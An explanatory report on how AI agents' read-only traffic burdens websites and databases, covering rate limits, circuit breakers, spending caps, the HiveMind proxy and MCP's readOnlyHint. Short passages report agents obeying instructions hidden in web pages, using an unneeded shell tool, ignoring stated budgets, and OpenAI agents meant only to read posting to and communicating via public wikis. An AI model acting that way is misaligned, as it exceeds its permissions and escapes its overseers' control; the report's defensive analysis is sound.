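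A valid signature doesn't prove that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised the request. An operator whose address has a bad reputation can set up another, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. Their protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". A sensible owner would therefore give new addresses a small bucket and increase it for those whose operators behave well.

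Signatures can also be copied. A signature that covers only the site's domain is valid for any page there until it expires, and the draft recommends a maximum lifetime of 24 hours. Someone who got hold of a signed request could send thousands of copies and use up an honest agent's permits. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare suggests an expiry of about one minute, which leaves much less time to send copies.

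In late 2026 the protocol is in use but not yet a finished standard. The IETF's working group adopted it as a draft on 1 September. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google calls its signing experimental, signs only some requests and advises sites to keep using network addresses as their main check. Meta began signing some requests from Muse around 12 October without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) cites a DataDome researcher who still saw only a "relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta.

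An owner who refused all unsigned requests would therefore block many honest agents and almost every human visitor. Some agents may never sign their requests. Loosemore (2026) points out in *Know Your Agent* that an agent working in a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer.

Signatures usually identify the company that runs the agent rather than the person using it, so a site still can't tell which of a million customers started a runaway loop. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this as part of the problem. One proposed solution is a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that represents one account. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that sites can use it to act against a single account behind a shared agent. A site could then give each customer a separate bucket.

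Using the same code for an account on every site would put privacy at risk, because the sites could combine their records of what that person's agent had read. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, writes that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco, and asks what this identification means for the people the agents act for. Alternatively, a site that already knows a person could vouch for them without revealing who they are. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes tokens for this purpose, which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

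### Cheaper routes for bulk readers

Owners can also reduce load by giving bulk readers a better way to get the data. The simplest is a data dump, a file with a complete copy. Everyone downloads the same file, so the owner can serve it from a cache or an ordinary file server without any database searches. According to Malyshev's slides, Wikidata published a full dump every week in 2018, and the compressed file was 42 gigabytes.

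A file of that size takes about an hour to download at 100 megabits a second, and the historian's agent would then have to unpack and search it. The forty thousand lookups would take a little over two hours at five a second, so the dump might not save much time. For a single project, it would be easier to send 80 queries for 500 scientists each. A dump makes more sense for someone who runs projects like this every week, or for a company whose customers all ask about the same data.

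The owner could use the error message to tell agents that a dump exists, with a line such as "To read more than 1,000 records, download this file". Ordinary retry code would ignore the sentence, but an agent's model may change its plan in response. This seems easy to try, though it works only if the tool passes the full message to the model.

Bulk readers who use dumps can still run into limits meant for scrapers. Geneea, a company that keeps its own copy of Wikidata, filled it from the published dumps and then fetched only the changes. In Wikimedia's *Wikidata updater from wikidata-query-rdf is blocked*, Geneea complained that Wikidata began blocking its update program around the end of 2025, even though the program's label included a web address and an e-mail address. A company that gives up its own copy because of such a block may send its queries to the public service instead.

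The system's owner can also offer a paid interface. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's service for large users, now has trial interfaces for Wikidata that provide single facts or a live stream of changes. A price per request gives an agent's operator a reason to avoid unnecessary requests. Small users may be unable to pay, so the owner would probably want to keep a free allowance.

### Proof-of-work checks

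Some sites make a visitor's computer solve a puzzle before they show a page. The server sends a piece of text, and the browser has to find a number that, combined with the text, produces a scrambled value starting with, say, 20 binary zeros. There is no known shortcut, so finding the number takes about a million guesses on average, but the server can check it with one calculation.

The advantage of making visitors solve a puzzle is that the system's owner doesn't need to know who they are. A scraper that switches to a new address has to solve a new puzzle.

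But solving the puzzles costs little for anyone with a budget. Suppose a computer makes a million guesses a second. A scraper would need to solve 1,000 puzzles to get the 1,000 buckets in the earlier example, which would take about 17 minutes. Renting a processor core for that long, at four cents an hour, costs just over one cent. Even solving a separate puzzle for each of a million pages would cost only about $11. The owner could make the puzzles ten times harder, but a person with a slow phone might then wait most of a minute to read one article.

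These checks also stop some harmless programs entirely. A fetcher that reads only the text of a page can't run the puzzle's script, and neither can a browser with scripts turned off, so both fail after one request. A scraper equipped to run the script still gets through.

Requiring a login can also make a site worse for human visitors. *Fighting bots is fighting humans* quotes the writer Molly White, who fears that sites protecting themselves from scrapers "will go too far in the anti-human direction". Its author agrees that a compulsory login is a poor experience, but thinks it fair for sites to block some bots.

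### Sites that close to agents

In October 2026 The Verge, a technology news site, reported that well-known websites were turning away users of agents from Meta, OpenAI, xAI and a startup called Instinct. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes the report at length. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons, and Amazon said that continued access by the agent Muse violated its policies. Users also reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak. However, Walmart, Gap and Best Buy let Muse shop on their sites.

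The reasons in this report are about security, site policies and payment, not overload. Many of the tasks were purchases or bookings, which aren't read-only. The report is therefore weak evidence that agents are straining websites by reading them. However, a site that blocks an agent to stop purchases may also stop it from reading.

Some blocks are accidental. InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026) reports that Muse ran into checks at Walmart even though Walmart is one of Meta's partners. The Verge said Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets, but InternetUA says Delta hadn't confirmed blocking any particular tool on purpose.

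Site owners have a reasonable case for blocking. They pay for the servers, and many can't afford to buy more for visitors who may bring them no income. They also have to act quickly during an overload, often with little information. A volunteer who runs a small archive may be able to block all cloud providers in a few minutes, while limits based on how much work each request takes, and separate worker pools, could take weeks to build.

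Agent users can reply that they are only reading pages the site has already made public. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, reports that when Amazon blocked Muse, Meta argued that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it. Techdirt's *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* points out that many visually impaired people rely on software to read websites for them, and that a norm against all such tools could exclude them. In another essay published by Techdirt, EFF, a digital-rights group, defends automated reading because journalists, archivists and price-comparison services depend on it, but concedes that AI bots can slow sites down or take them offline.

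Blocking may also make agents' answers worse. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. These rules were written for crawlers, and many agents don't follow them, but agents that did would have easier access to unreliable sites than to reputable ones.

If the only concern is availability, a low limit is usually better than a block. Suppose each unknown client gets a store of five permits and one new permit every ten seconds, and reading a page uses one permit. An agent that reads two pages to answer a question wouldn't be delayed, while a client would need more than a day to read 10,000 pages. The limit fails against a scraper with 10,000 addresses, which could read 50,000 pages almost at once. The owner may then have to use puzzles or blocks, and some harmless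 agents will lose access until the scraper is gone.

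## Limits set on the agent

An operator that limits its own agents gives site owners less reason to block them, and can also stop problems that no single site owner could notice. If the historian's twenty helpers read 600 pages spread across forty archives, each archive receives about fifteen requests, which looks harmless even if the agent is stuck in a loop. Only the operator knows that all 600 reads belong to one task.

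The operator also knows which agents belong together. A thousand agents working for different customers may reach a database from a thousand network addresses, and the database's owner would have to treat them as separate clients. Their operator can send all the requests through one program and slow the whole group down. Holding a request back also saves the database the work of refusing it.

### How a circuit breaker works

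A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service and later tests whether it has recovered. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states, named after electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed:

| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes through, and the breaker counts failures | Too many failures within a set period open the breaker |
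| Open | It fails at once without reaching the service | A timer runs out, and the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A few test calls go through | Enough successes close the breaker, while one failure opens it again |

Suppose a breaker opens after five failures and then allows one test call every 30 seconds. An archive goes down, and an agent tries to call it every two seconds. The breaker opens after eight seconds, so the archive receives 24 calls in the first ten minutes instead of 300.

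By default, a circuit breaker in Microsoft's .NET library waits five seconds before sending a test call. That suits a short network fault, but overloads can last for hours, and a single breaker with this setting would send 2,880 test calls in four hours. Microsoft suggests starting with a wait of a few seconds and increasing it to a few minutes if the fault persists.

The operator also has to decide what counts as a failure. Timeouts and 503 ("Service Unavailable") replies should count, but a 404 ("Not Found") shouldn't, because a server that correctly reports a missing page is working. If an overloaded service's reply includes a wait time of a few minutes, the circuit breaker can open immediately and stay open for that long. Any retry code also has to stop while the breaker is open.

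A breaker can cover too much or too little. Microsoft warns against using one for several independent parts of a service, such as the pieces of a database split across machines, because a fault in one part would block calls to the healthy ones. But if an archive's website and search page use the same database and each has its own breaker, an agent blocked from one page may switch to the other and keep querying the same database.

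### Separate breakers and shared breakers

Breakers are much less effective when every agent has its own. If 1,000 agents each need five failures to open their breakers, the failing service receives 5,000 calls before all the breakers are open. If each breaker then tests for recovery every 30 seconds, the service still receives about 33 calls a second until the outage ends. That is a third of what the server in the queueing example can handle.

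Some breakers may never open. A helper that makes only four calls to an archive can't reach the five failures that would open its breaker, so 1,000 such helpers could send 4,000 failing calls without opening any.

A shared circuit breaker counts failures across all agents and blocks new calls after five failures, although calls already in progress may still fail. If 1,000 agents each have one call in progress when the breaker opens, the service receives about 1,000 failing calls, instead of the 5,000 it would receive if each agent had its own breaker. The shared breaker then lets through one test call every 30 seconds.

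Agents can share a circuit breaker by sending their requests through the same proxy. If they run on many machines, they can instead check a common record. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* stores an open breaker's expiry time in a database table, and an administrator can open or close the breaker by changing that time. An operator who gets a complaint from a site's owner could change the time to stop every agent's calls to the site at once.

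A circuit breaker shared by a thousand agents should open when a large share of recent calls fail, for example half of the last 20, rather than after five failures. Even on a healthy service where 1% of calls fail at random, five failures occur about every 500 calls, and a thousand agents make that many calls quickly. One faulty agent could still open the breaker for everyone by sending queries that always time out, so the operator might also require failures from several agents.

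### Caps on steps and time

A circuit breaker responds only to failures, so it doesn't stop an agent whose reads all succeed but don't advance its task. The operator needs a cap on reads to stop that agent.

Most agent frameworks cap the number of steps, but the defaults vary a lot. The default limit in version 0.6.0 of OpenAI's Agents SDK was 10 turns, according to a late-2025 copy of the documentation on Tessl. A turn is one call to the model plus any tool calls that result. Narrative, a software company, recommends a cap of 3 rounds for trivial prompts and 8 to 15 for multi-step research. In March 2026, Cloudflare raised the default limit for Workflows, its service for long-running programs in general, from 1,024 steps to 10,000 (*Workflows step limit increased to 25,000 steps per instance*, 2026).

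LangGraph, a popular library for building agents, also has a default limit. LangChain, its developer, says complex programs may reach the limit naturally and shows how to set it to 1,000.

A step limit may not limit requests very much. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi was puzzled by a LangGraph agent that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50. A reply explained that parallel tool calls count as one step. Under that limit, the simplest kind of agent can make 25 model calls and 24 rounds of tool calls. If each round has 20 parallel reads, the agent makes 480 reads.

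The reply suggests separate caps on model calls and tool calls, for example 15 and 60, with a limit of 200 steps as a backstop. But even a cap on tool calls doesn't help if one call starts a script that fetches ten thousand pages. To limit load on other systems, the operator has to count requests as they leave its network.

A time cap is cruder but also covers scripts, provided it stops them along with the agent. If twenty helpers each read a page every three seconds, a five-minute cap limits them to 2,000 pages in total.

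### Caps on money

Many cost caps add up the price of each call after it has finished. The cap in *Persistent Billable State* (2026) blocks later calls once the limit is crossed, but it does not stop the call that crosses it. If an agent with a $5 cap sends BigQuery a query that scans eight tebibytes, the operator pays $50. The operator therefore also needs a cap on each query or a program that estimates the cost of a call before sending it.

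*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents that overspent, from public bug reports in 21 projects. In the worst case, one user lost about $2,150. The full catalogue has 110 entries, including missing features and requests for them. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries, but two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately on the groups. Khan chose the projects partly because they had such reports, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

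Parallel helpers can exceed a cap that works for one agent. Suppose a task has $1 left, and twenty helpers are each about to make a call that costs 80 cents. If they all check the budget at the same moment, each finds enough money, and together they spend $16. In Khan's test, helpers that shared a budget overspent in all 30 runs. When a lock let only one helper at a time check the budget and claim part of it, the helpers overspent in none of 30 runs. A cap on requests to a website needs the same kind of lock.

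To be safe, the program has to reserve the most a call is likely to use. Khan's standard estimator reserved four to six times what was actually used, so the program may refuse some calls that the budget could have covered.

### Caps for each destination

An operator can keep its agents from concentrating their reads on one small archive by limiting each task to, say, 100 pages per site and capping the combined request rate of all its agents to each site.

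In the earlier example, twenty helpers sent almost seven requests a second to a server already at 90% of capacity, and the mean time per request rose from 100 to 300 milliseconds. If the operator limits the helpers to one request a second in total, the mean time rises to only 111 milliseconds. They then need ten minutes to fetch 600 pages instead of a minute and a half, which the historian would probably accept.

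The rate limit has to apply to the combined requests from all the operator's tasks. If 1,000 tasks can each send one request a second to the same archive, the archive may receive 1,000 requests a second.

### When an agent reaches a cap

A badly designed cap on an agent's turns can create more load. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's software describes losing both the agent's answer and its last tool result when the agent ran out of turns. A user who loses this work may restart the task, and the agent then repeats every read.

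OpenAI's *Running agents* explains how developers can return a prepared reply instead of an error when an agent reaches its turn limit. The reply should give the reason for stopping. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that ran out of budget and one that lacked evidence. More steps might help the agent that ran out of budget, but the other would probably just keep searching. LangGraph can save an agent's progress after each step, so a person can raise the limit and continue.

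### Loop detection

An agent with a cap of 200 steps can spend all 200 in a loop. A loop detector tries to stop it sooner.

The simplest detector checks for repeated calls to the same tool, which Narrative's documentation treats as a sign that the model is looping rather than just hitting a cap that is too low. A detector that checks only for identical calls misses an agent that rewords its searches, and Kraishan found that agents rarely repeat a call exactly. A better detector also compares results, because an agent whose last twenty searches returned nothing it hadn't already read is probably making no progress.

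Both methods cause false alarms. An agent waiting for an archive to prepare a large file may check once a minute and get the same answer each time until the file is ready. A slow but sensible search can also look like a loop.

False alarms can outnumber real loops. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs are loops, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 2% of the normal runs. It would flag 95 loops and 198 normal runs. An operator with such a detector would do better to slow a flagged agent or have a person check it than to stop it immediately.

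The program can also ask the model whether it still expects to finish. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. They then replayed each run, asking the model at every turn to estimate how much more it would need or declare the task impossible. Stopping when the model declared a task impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs. It also ended some runs that would have succeeded, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

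That is a small loss, but the warnings came late. In failed runs, the models still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget. All the models underestimated how many tokens they would need more often than they overestimated it. The study measured tokens, not requests to other systems, so the saving in requests to a website could be larger or smaller.

### Shared caches and merged requests

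An operator can also give its agents a shared cache so that they don't fetch the same page twice, which reduces load without stopping any agent.

The cache saves more requests when the agents read more of the same pages. Suppose each of the historian's twenty helpers reads 30 pages, and five of these pages, such as an archive's search instructions, are the same for all of them. The cache then reduces 600 requests to 505. It would save far more if a thousand people asked the same question after a news story.

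A cache doesn't help until the first reply has arrived. If all twenty helpers request the same page at once, the operator's proxy can merge their requests into one, much as OpenAI's lock does for its database.

Merging identical requests helps most when a server is slow. If agents ask for the same page twice a second and it arrives in 0.05 seconds, there is rarely anything to merge. If the page takes ten seconds, about twenty more requests arrive during the wait, and without merging, each would add to the overload.

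When a circuit breaker is open, the proxy can return a stored copy instead of an error, as Microsoft suggests. The copy should include its date, since an old page may be fine for looking up a birthplace but not a train timetable. The operator must also store pages behind a login separately for each customer, or one customer's agent could receive another customer's records.

### HiveMind

HiveMind, the proxy that Agyemang and colleagues described in April 2026, combines many of these limits. It protects the interfaces through which agents call their models. Anthropic and OpenAI send the client's number of remaining requests in the headers of their replies (the descriptive fields sent with the content). HiveMind reads this number and pauses the agents when two or fewer requests remain and they make up less than 10% of the limit. For services that don't send the number, HiveMind counts the requests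 it has sent in the last minute.

HiveMind also adjusts how many requests can be in progress at once. While the average reply time stays within a target, such as two seconds for OpenAI, it raises the limit by 0.5 at each update. If replies become too slow or a call fails, it halves the limit. One error therefore cuts a limit of eight to four, and restoring it takes eight good updates. Internet connections have long used the same rule to avoid congestion.

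The proxy has a shared circuit breaker that opens when at least half of 20 calls fail. It then waits ten seconds and sends one test call. The failures that open the breaker also lower the limit on simultaneous requests, so the waiting agents can't all send requests at full speed as soon as it closes.

Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind with simulated agents and a simulated model interface:

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Simulated faults | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with it |
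|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | None | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% of calls fail | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 15% of calls fail | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | 60 | Sudden delays | 100% | 0% |

The comparison probably overstates HiveMind's benefit because the simulated agents stopped at their first unrecoverable error, while many real agents use libraries that retry. In a test with ten agents and two real model servers on a local machine, no agents failed with or without HiveMind.

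The researchers also turned off one feature at a time in the 11-agent test. Without retries, 64% of the agents failed. One agent failed without the rule for raising and halving the limit, and none failed without header tracking or without the cap on simultaneous requests. With every feature on, no agents failed in these tests, but 18% failed in the main comparison. A difference of one or two agents therefore means little, and only the effect of retries is clear.

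Much of HiveMind's design should carry over to agents that read websites and databases. A proxy can cap simultaneous requests to an archive, halve the cap after an error, obey waiting times and use a shared circuit breaker. The parts that depend on model providers need more work. A website may not report how many requests a client has left, and a database query may be slow because it is complex, not because the server is overloaded. HiveMind's token budgets limit each agent's use of its model, which protects a website only indirectly.

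The finding about retries is the least likely to apply to other shared systems. The study measured whether agents survived, and retries help an agent survive even when they worsen an overload. For an overloaded archive, the circuit breaker and the cap on simultaneous requests probably matter more. Nobody has reported testing HiveMind with a website or a database.

### What caps cost

A cap also stops some agents that would have finished. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task, after checking that every task could be solved within those limits. Running out of turns or tokens still accounted for 5 of 11 failures in retail tasks and 5 of 6 in tasks with customer records. These samples are small, and the agents used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

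The agents ran out of turns or tokens because they read inefficiently. In the retail tasks, some repeatedly looked up products or took several turns to fetch a customer's profile and then the orders. In the customer-record tasks, one search could return more than 200 cases, which used up the tokens. Song and colleagues changed the tools so that a request for a profile also returned the orders, and a request for cases also returned their average handling time. Three of the five tasks in each group that had hit the cap then succeeded.

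Bundling reads saves turns, but it may add load if the agent doesn't need the extra data. It works best when one read almost always follows another, as with profiles and orders.

A cap can also penalise careful work. In a set of medical tasks, agents often missed part of a patient's history at first. When the researchers made the rest easier to find, the agents read more and hit a limit on four tasks where they had not hit one before.

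Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between saving tokens and solving tasks in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, using a small open model that repaired faulty programs. A budget large enough for about two attempts reduced the share of solved tasks from 73.5% to 53.5% and cut average use per run from 10,088 tokens to 630, about a sixteenth as many.

An operator could start every task with a low cap and raise it only for tasks that reach it. This works if the agent can resume where it stopped. If it has to start again, it sends the same requests to websites twice.

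### Why limits belong outside the model

An agent may exceed a limit that is only written in its instructions, such as "use no more than 100 requests", although this kind of limit is easier to set than an enforced one. Nabi and colleagues tested this by stating a budget of 1,532 tokens without enforcing it. Runs used 9,281 tokens on average, about six times the stated budget and only 8% less than with no budget. A stronger model might follow the instruction better, but the much stronger models in Lin and colleagues' study still tended to underestimate how much they would need.

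Telling the model about a limit can still be useful if software also enforces it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that shows an agent how many calls it has left for each tool, to help it plan. The evidence that stating a limit helps is mixed. When Nabi and colleagues enforced a budget and also stated it, the agents solved 57.9% of tasks, compared with 60.7% when the prompt contained an unrelated sentence of similar length instead. But a model can use a message such as "12 searches left" more easily than it can count its own tokens.

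Other text in the prompt can also weaken the effect of instructions. Text on a web page can lead a model to treat its task as unfinished, but it can't change a request count kept by a separate program. That program can also add up the requests of twenty helpers, even if none of them has a record of what the others have sent.

Even enforced limits can fail if they cover only the model's calls. Endless background scripts, like those in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, use no turns or tokens. To limit such scripts, the operator can block all network access except through the proxy that counts requests, keep the proxy's settings where the agent can't change them, and shut down the agent's sandbox when the task ends.

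## Whether "read-only" is a meaningful safety category

An operator can cap an agent's requests, running time and spending, but whether an action needs a person's approval usually depends on whether it reads or writes.

### How agent software uses the label

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects tools to models, has a field for this. A server offers tools, and the agent's software (the client) calls them when the model asks. The server's developer can attach annotations to each tool, including one named `readOnlyHint`. According to Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, the value "true" means that the tool "does not modify its environment". There are five annotations in all:

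| Field | What it describes | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `title` | The tool's name for display | None |
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes may destroy something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

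None of these fields describes how much work a call causes, how often a client may make one or what it costs. The nearest is `idempotentHint`, which can help a client decide whether to retry a failed call. But it applies only to tools that change something, so a developer can't use it to warn that repeating a slow read adds load. WebMCP, a related interface that lets web pages offer tools to agents, has the same gap. Puppeteer's *WebMCPAnnotation interface* lists a read-only hint, a hint about untrusted content and an "autosubmit" marker.

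A server's developer can also set the field wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use such a flag "knowing that it's not trustable" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the compromise, clients must treat every annotation as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. A tool with no annotations counts as one that may write and destroy data, so forgetting the field mostly causes unnecessary prompts.

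Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) covers load separately, requiring servers to limit the rate of tool calls. But it gives no figure, and there is no standard annotation from which a client could learn the limit before reaching it.

Agent products use the read-only hint mostly to skip approval prompts. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, write actions in that mode need confirmation by default, and a tool without the hint counts as a write. Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, reports that Codex's similar "writes" mode runs read-only tools without asking, but asks each time the agent tries to use a tool that can write. Codex also asks if a tool carries both the read-only and destructive hints.

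Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads files in its working folder without approval. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says that a built-in set of shell commands, including `grep`, `find` and `du`, also runs without a prompt in every mode. These commands burden only the user's laptop if the project folder is stored there, but if the folder is on a file server that a whole department uses, a single `du` command, which adds up file sizes, can make that server look up every file in the folder.

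Some reads are blocked or need approval. OpenAI says that Codex, with its "Auto" preset, asks before it runs a command that needs network access. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests blocking general download commands and allowing the web-fetching tool only for chosen domains. These settings control where an agent reads, but they don't limit how many pages it reads on an approved domain.

The read-only label can also raise the request rate. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, `readOnlyHint` determines whether a tool can run in parallel with other read-only tools (*Give Claude custom tools*). Codex also uses the label to run tools in parallel, and runs other tools one at a time (Vaughan, 2026, *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI*). This is safe for the data, but it can put more load on the server at once. If an agent requests twenty database queries that take ten seconds each, running them in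 parallel occupies half of the server's 40 workers at once, whereas running them one after another keeps one worker busy for 200 seconds.

### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance on agents mostly singles out writes for extra checks, though it rarely says outright that reading is low-risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want human review where a mistake would do serious harm, and give the examples of system resets, the deletion of critical records and "network egress" (traffic leaving the organisation's network). They also suggest separate roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". An organisation following this advice would probably check most internal reads only lightly, since a read seems to leave nothing to reverse.

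OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly distinguishes searching tickets from changing records, and recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. But it also treats reading as a risk, warning that "disclosure cannot always be undone" and that a connector that can only read today may gain a write action in an update. It lists repeated actions that disrupt services or create costs as a separate kind of failure, to be remedied with an enforceable limit on execution and delegation.

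So the guidance supports usually requiring less approval for reading than for writing, but not assuming that an agent is safe because it can only read.

### The case for the label

The label is useful because it rules out the worst mistakes. An agent without write permission can't delete the historian's database, even if it misunderstands the task or follows instructions hidden in a web page. This matters because agents tend to use the tools they have. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a small experiment in which an agent had a tool for running shell commands as well as simpler tools for files. The task needed only the file tools, but the agent used the shell in four of ten runs. Telling the agent to be careful might have helped, but removing the unneeded tool is more reliable.

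A ban on writing is also easy to enforce through the database's own permissions. A rate limit is harder because the owner has to estimate the load from each query, choose a threshold and work out which requests belong to the same client, and the limit fails if the owner gets these wrong. GitHub's MCP tools have a read-only mode, which about 17% of users have turned on, according to Model Context Protocol.

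The harm from reading too much is usually temporary. If the historian's agent overloads the database for an hour, service normally returns soon after the requests stop. If the agent deletes a table, the owner has to restore it from a backup, which could lose almost a day of other people's edits if backups run nightly. Silent corruption is worse still. If the agent changed 400 of the 40,000 birthplaces, the errors might go unnoticed for months while other sites copied them. Users notice an outage within minutes. Some overloads continue after their trigger ends, but even after the four-day outage at Wikidata, the servers caught up on the edits they had missed.

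The label also lets people review fewer actions. Suppose an agent makes 600 reads and 5 writes, and a person takes five seconds to approve each action. Approving everything takes about 50 minutes, while approving only the writes takes 25 seconds. The extra time wouldn't add much safety. Goel notes that human approval is prone to fatigue, and someone who has just approved 400 harmless page reads will probably approve the next action without looking, even if it deletes something.

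An operator who could set only one restriction on an agent with access to important records should usually ban writing.

### The case against the label

The "read-only" label does not limit how much a client can read. In May 2026, queries from read-only clients blocked updates to Wikidata's query service and left its data stale. On metered cloud services, a read can also produce a large bill.

Letting an agent read without approval removes an unintended limit on its speed. If a person approves one read every five seconds, the agent can make only 12 reads a minute, so 600 reads take 50 minutes. Without the prompts, twenty helpers can finish them in 90 seconds. Restoring the prompts would be a bad solution, because each read looks harmless and the person can't see what the server is doing. But an operator who turns off approval for reads should replace it with a rate limit, and the label "read-only"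 doesn't indicate that one is needed.

Restricting an agent to read-only access also doesn't prevent disclosure. A read-only agent with access to a hospital's records can retrieve all of them, and restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a calendar bot that has access to everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. That access would be far too broad even if the bot were strictly read-only.

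The risk is greater when an agent has other tools. Model Context Protocol cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow instructions in someone else's text to send private data out. Reading can supply the first two and sometimes part of the third, since a request also sends information. For example, an agent that searches a public archive for a patient's name reveals the name to whoever runs the archive. We therefore can't tell from one tool's read-only label whether an agent's tools are safe in combination.

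Some reads also have side effects. Opening an e-mail may mark it as read, so its owner overlooks it. Opening a one-time link uses it up. A company may pay for each credit report it retrieves, and the inquiry may appear on the person's record. HTTP classifies a method as safe based on what the client asks for, even if the request changes something on the server. `readOnlyHint` has a broader definition, but a developer still has to decide whether a view counter or an invoice is part of the tool's "environment".

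These objections show that people rely on the "read-only" label to rule out more risks than it does, but none of them shows that an agent would be safer with write permission.

### Which harms survive perfect enforcement

One way to test the arguments is to imagine that the ban on writing never fails. No request from the agent can create, change or delete a record in the systems it reads, and no software bug or wrong setting lets one through. Some harms would then disappear:

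| Harm | Possible if the ban on writing never fails? |
|---|---|
| Deleted or corrupted records | No |
| Posts on other people's sites | No |
| Slow answers or an outage | Yes |
| Stale copies because readers crowd out updates | Yes |
| A large bill for queries | Yes |
| Disclosure of data the agent may read | Yes |
| Side effects of reading | Some |

The first two rows are failures of enforcement. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that in 2026, OpenAI agents tasked only with reading the web posted to public sites. Such a case is a reason to enforce read-only access better, but it doesn't show that the category itself is mistaken.

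Harm to availability belongs to the other group. The historian's agent used up the database's capacity with requests it was allowed to send, so there was no enforcement failure to fix. The same is true of the bill and of disclosure, although narrower permissions can reduce disclosure by limiting which records the agent may read.

Side effects are harder to classify. If marking an e-mail as read counts as changing a record, perfectly enforced read-only access would prevent it, perhaps by making the mail server return a message without updating its status. But a log entry is also a new record, and few servers could answer requests without making any such changes. An owner therefore has to separate the data that people care about from the system's own bookkeeping, and the line won't always be obvious. The "read" marker on an e-mail is arguably data that people care about.

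An agent with write access and a perfect rate limit can't overload the database, but it can still delete a table, because that takes only one request. Write restrictions and rate limits therefore protect against different harms, and an owner who wants protection from both harms needs both settings.

The read-only permission is valuable because an owner can use it without estimating how much harm each possible action could do. An opponent of the label might reply that with good enough limits, nobody would need to distinguish reads from writes. Every action would count against a budget for harm, and a deletion would use much more of it than a lookup. This is attractive in theory, but the owner would need a reasonable estimate of the harm from every possible action.

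### How OWASP classifies overload

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also treats the two problems separately. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models has entries for "Excessive Agency" and "Unbounded Consumption".

Excessive agency means that an agent has more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs. One of OWASP's examples is a tool that only has to read a database but connects with an account that can also insert, update and delete. Read-only access is the right fix for that. OWASP also mentions rate limits in its entry on excessive agency, but only as a way to reduce damage after something has gone wrong.

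Unbounded consumption covers excessive use of the model itself, which can slow the application or run up its owner's bill (OWASP calls the latter "denial of wallet"). The 2023 list had a narrower entry, "Model Denial of Service", while the newer entry covers both costs and outages. However, it mainly concerns harm to whoever runs the model, not to the archive that receives an agent's requests.

OWASP's 2023 list for programming interfaces fits the archive better. Its entry "Unrestricted Resource Consumption" lists eight limits that an interface may lack: limits on running time, memory, open files, processes, upload size, operations per request, records per reply, and spending on outside services. Only the upload limit is specific to writing. A read-only interface could lack the other seven and be just as vulnerable.

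These lists are expert judgements about which weaknesses matter, so they aren't evidence of how often agents cause overloads. They show that security specialists had a category for this harm, with its own remedies, before agents became common. A developer who checks a tool only against the entry on excessive agency would miss the risk of overload.

### Impaired availability in US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, also counts lost availability as damage. It defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information, which covers an overloaded server as well as a deleted table.

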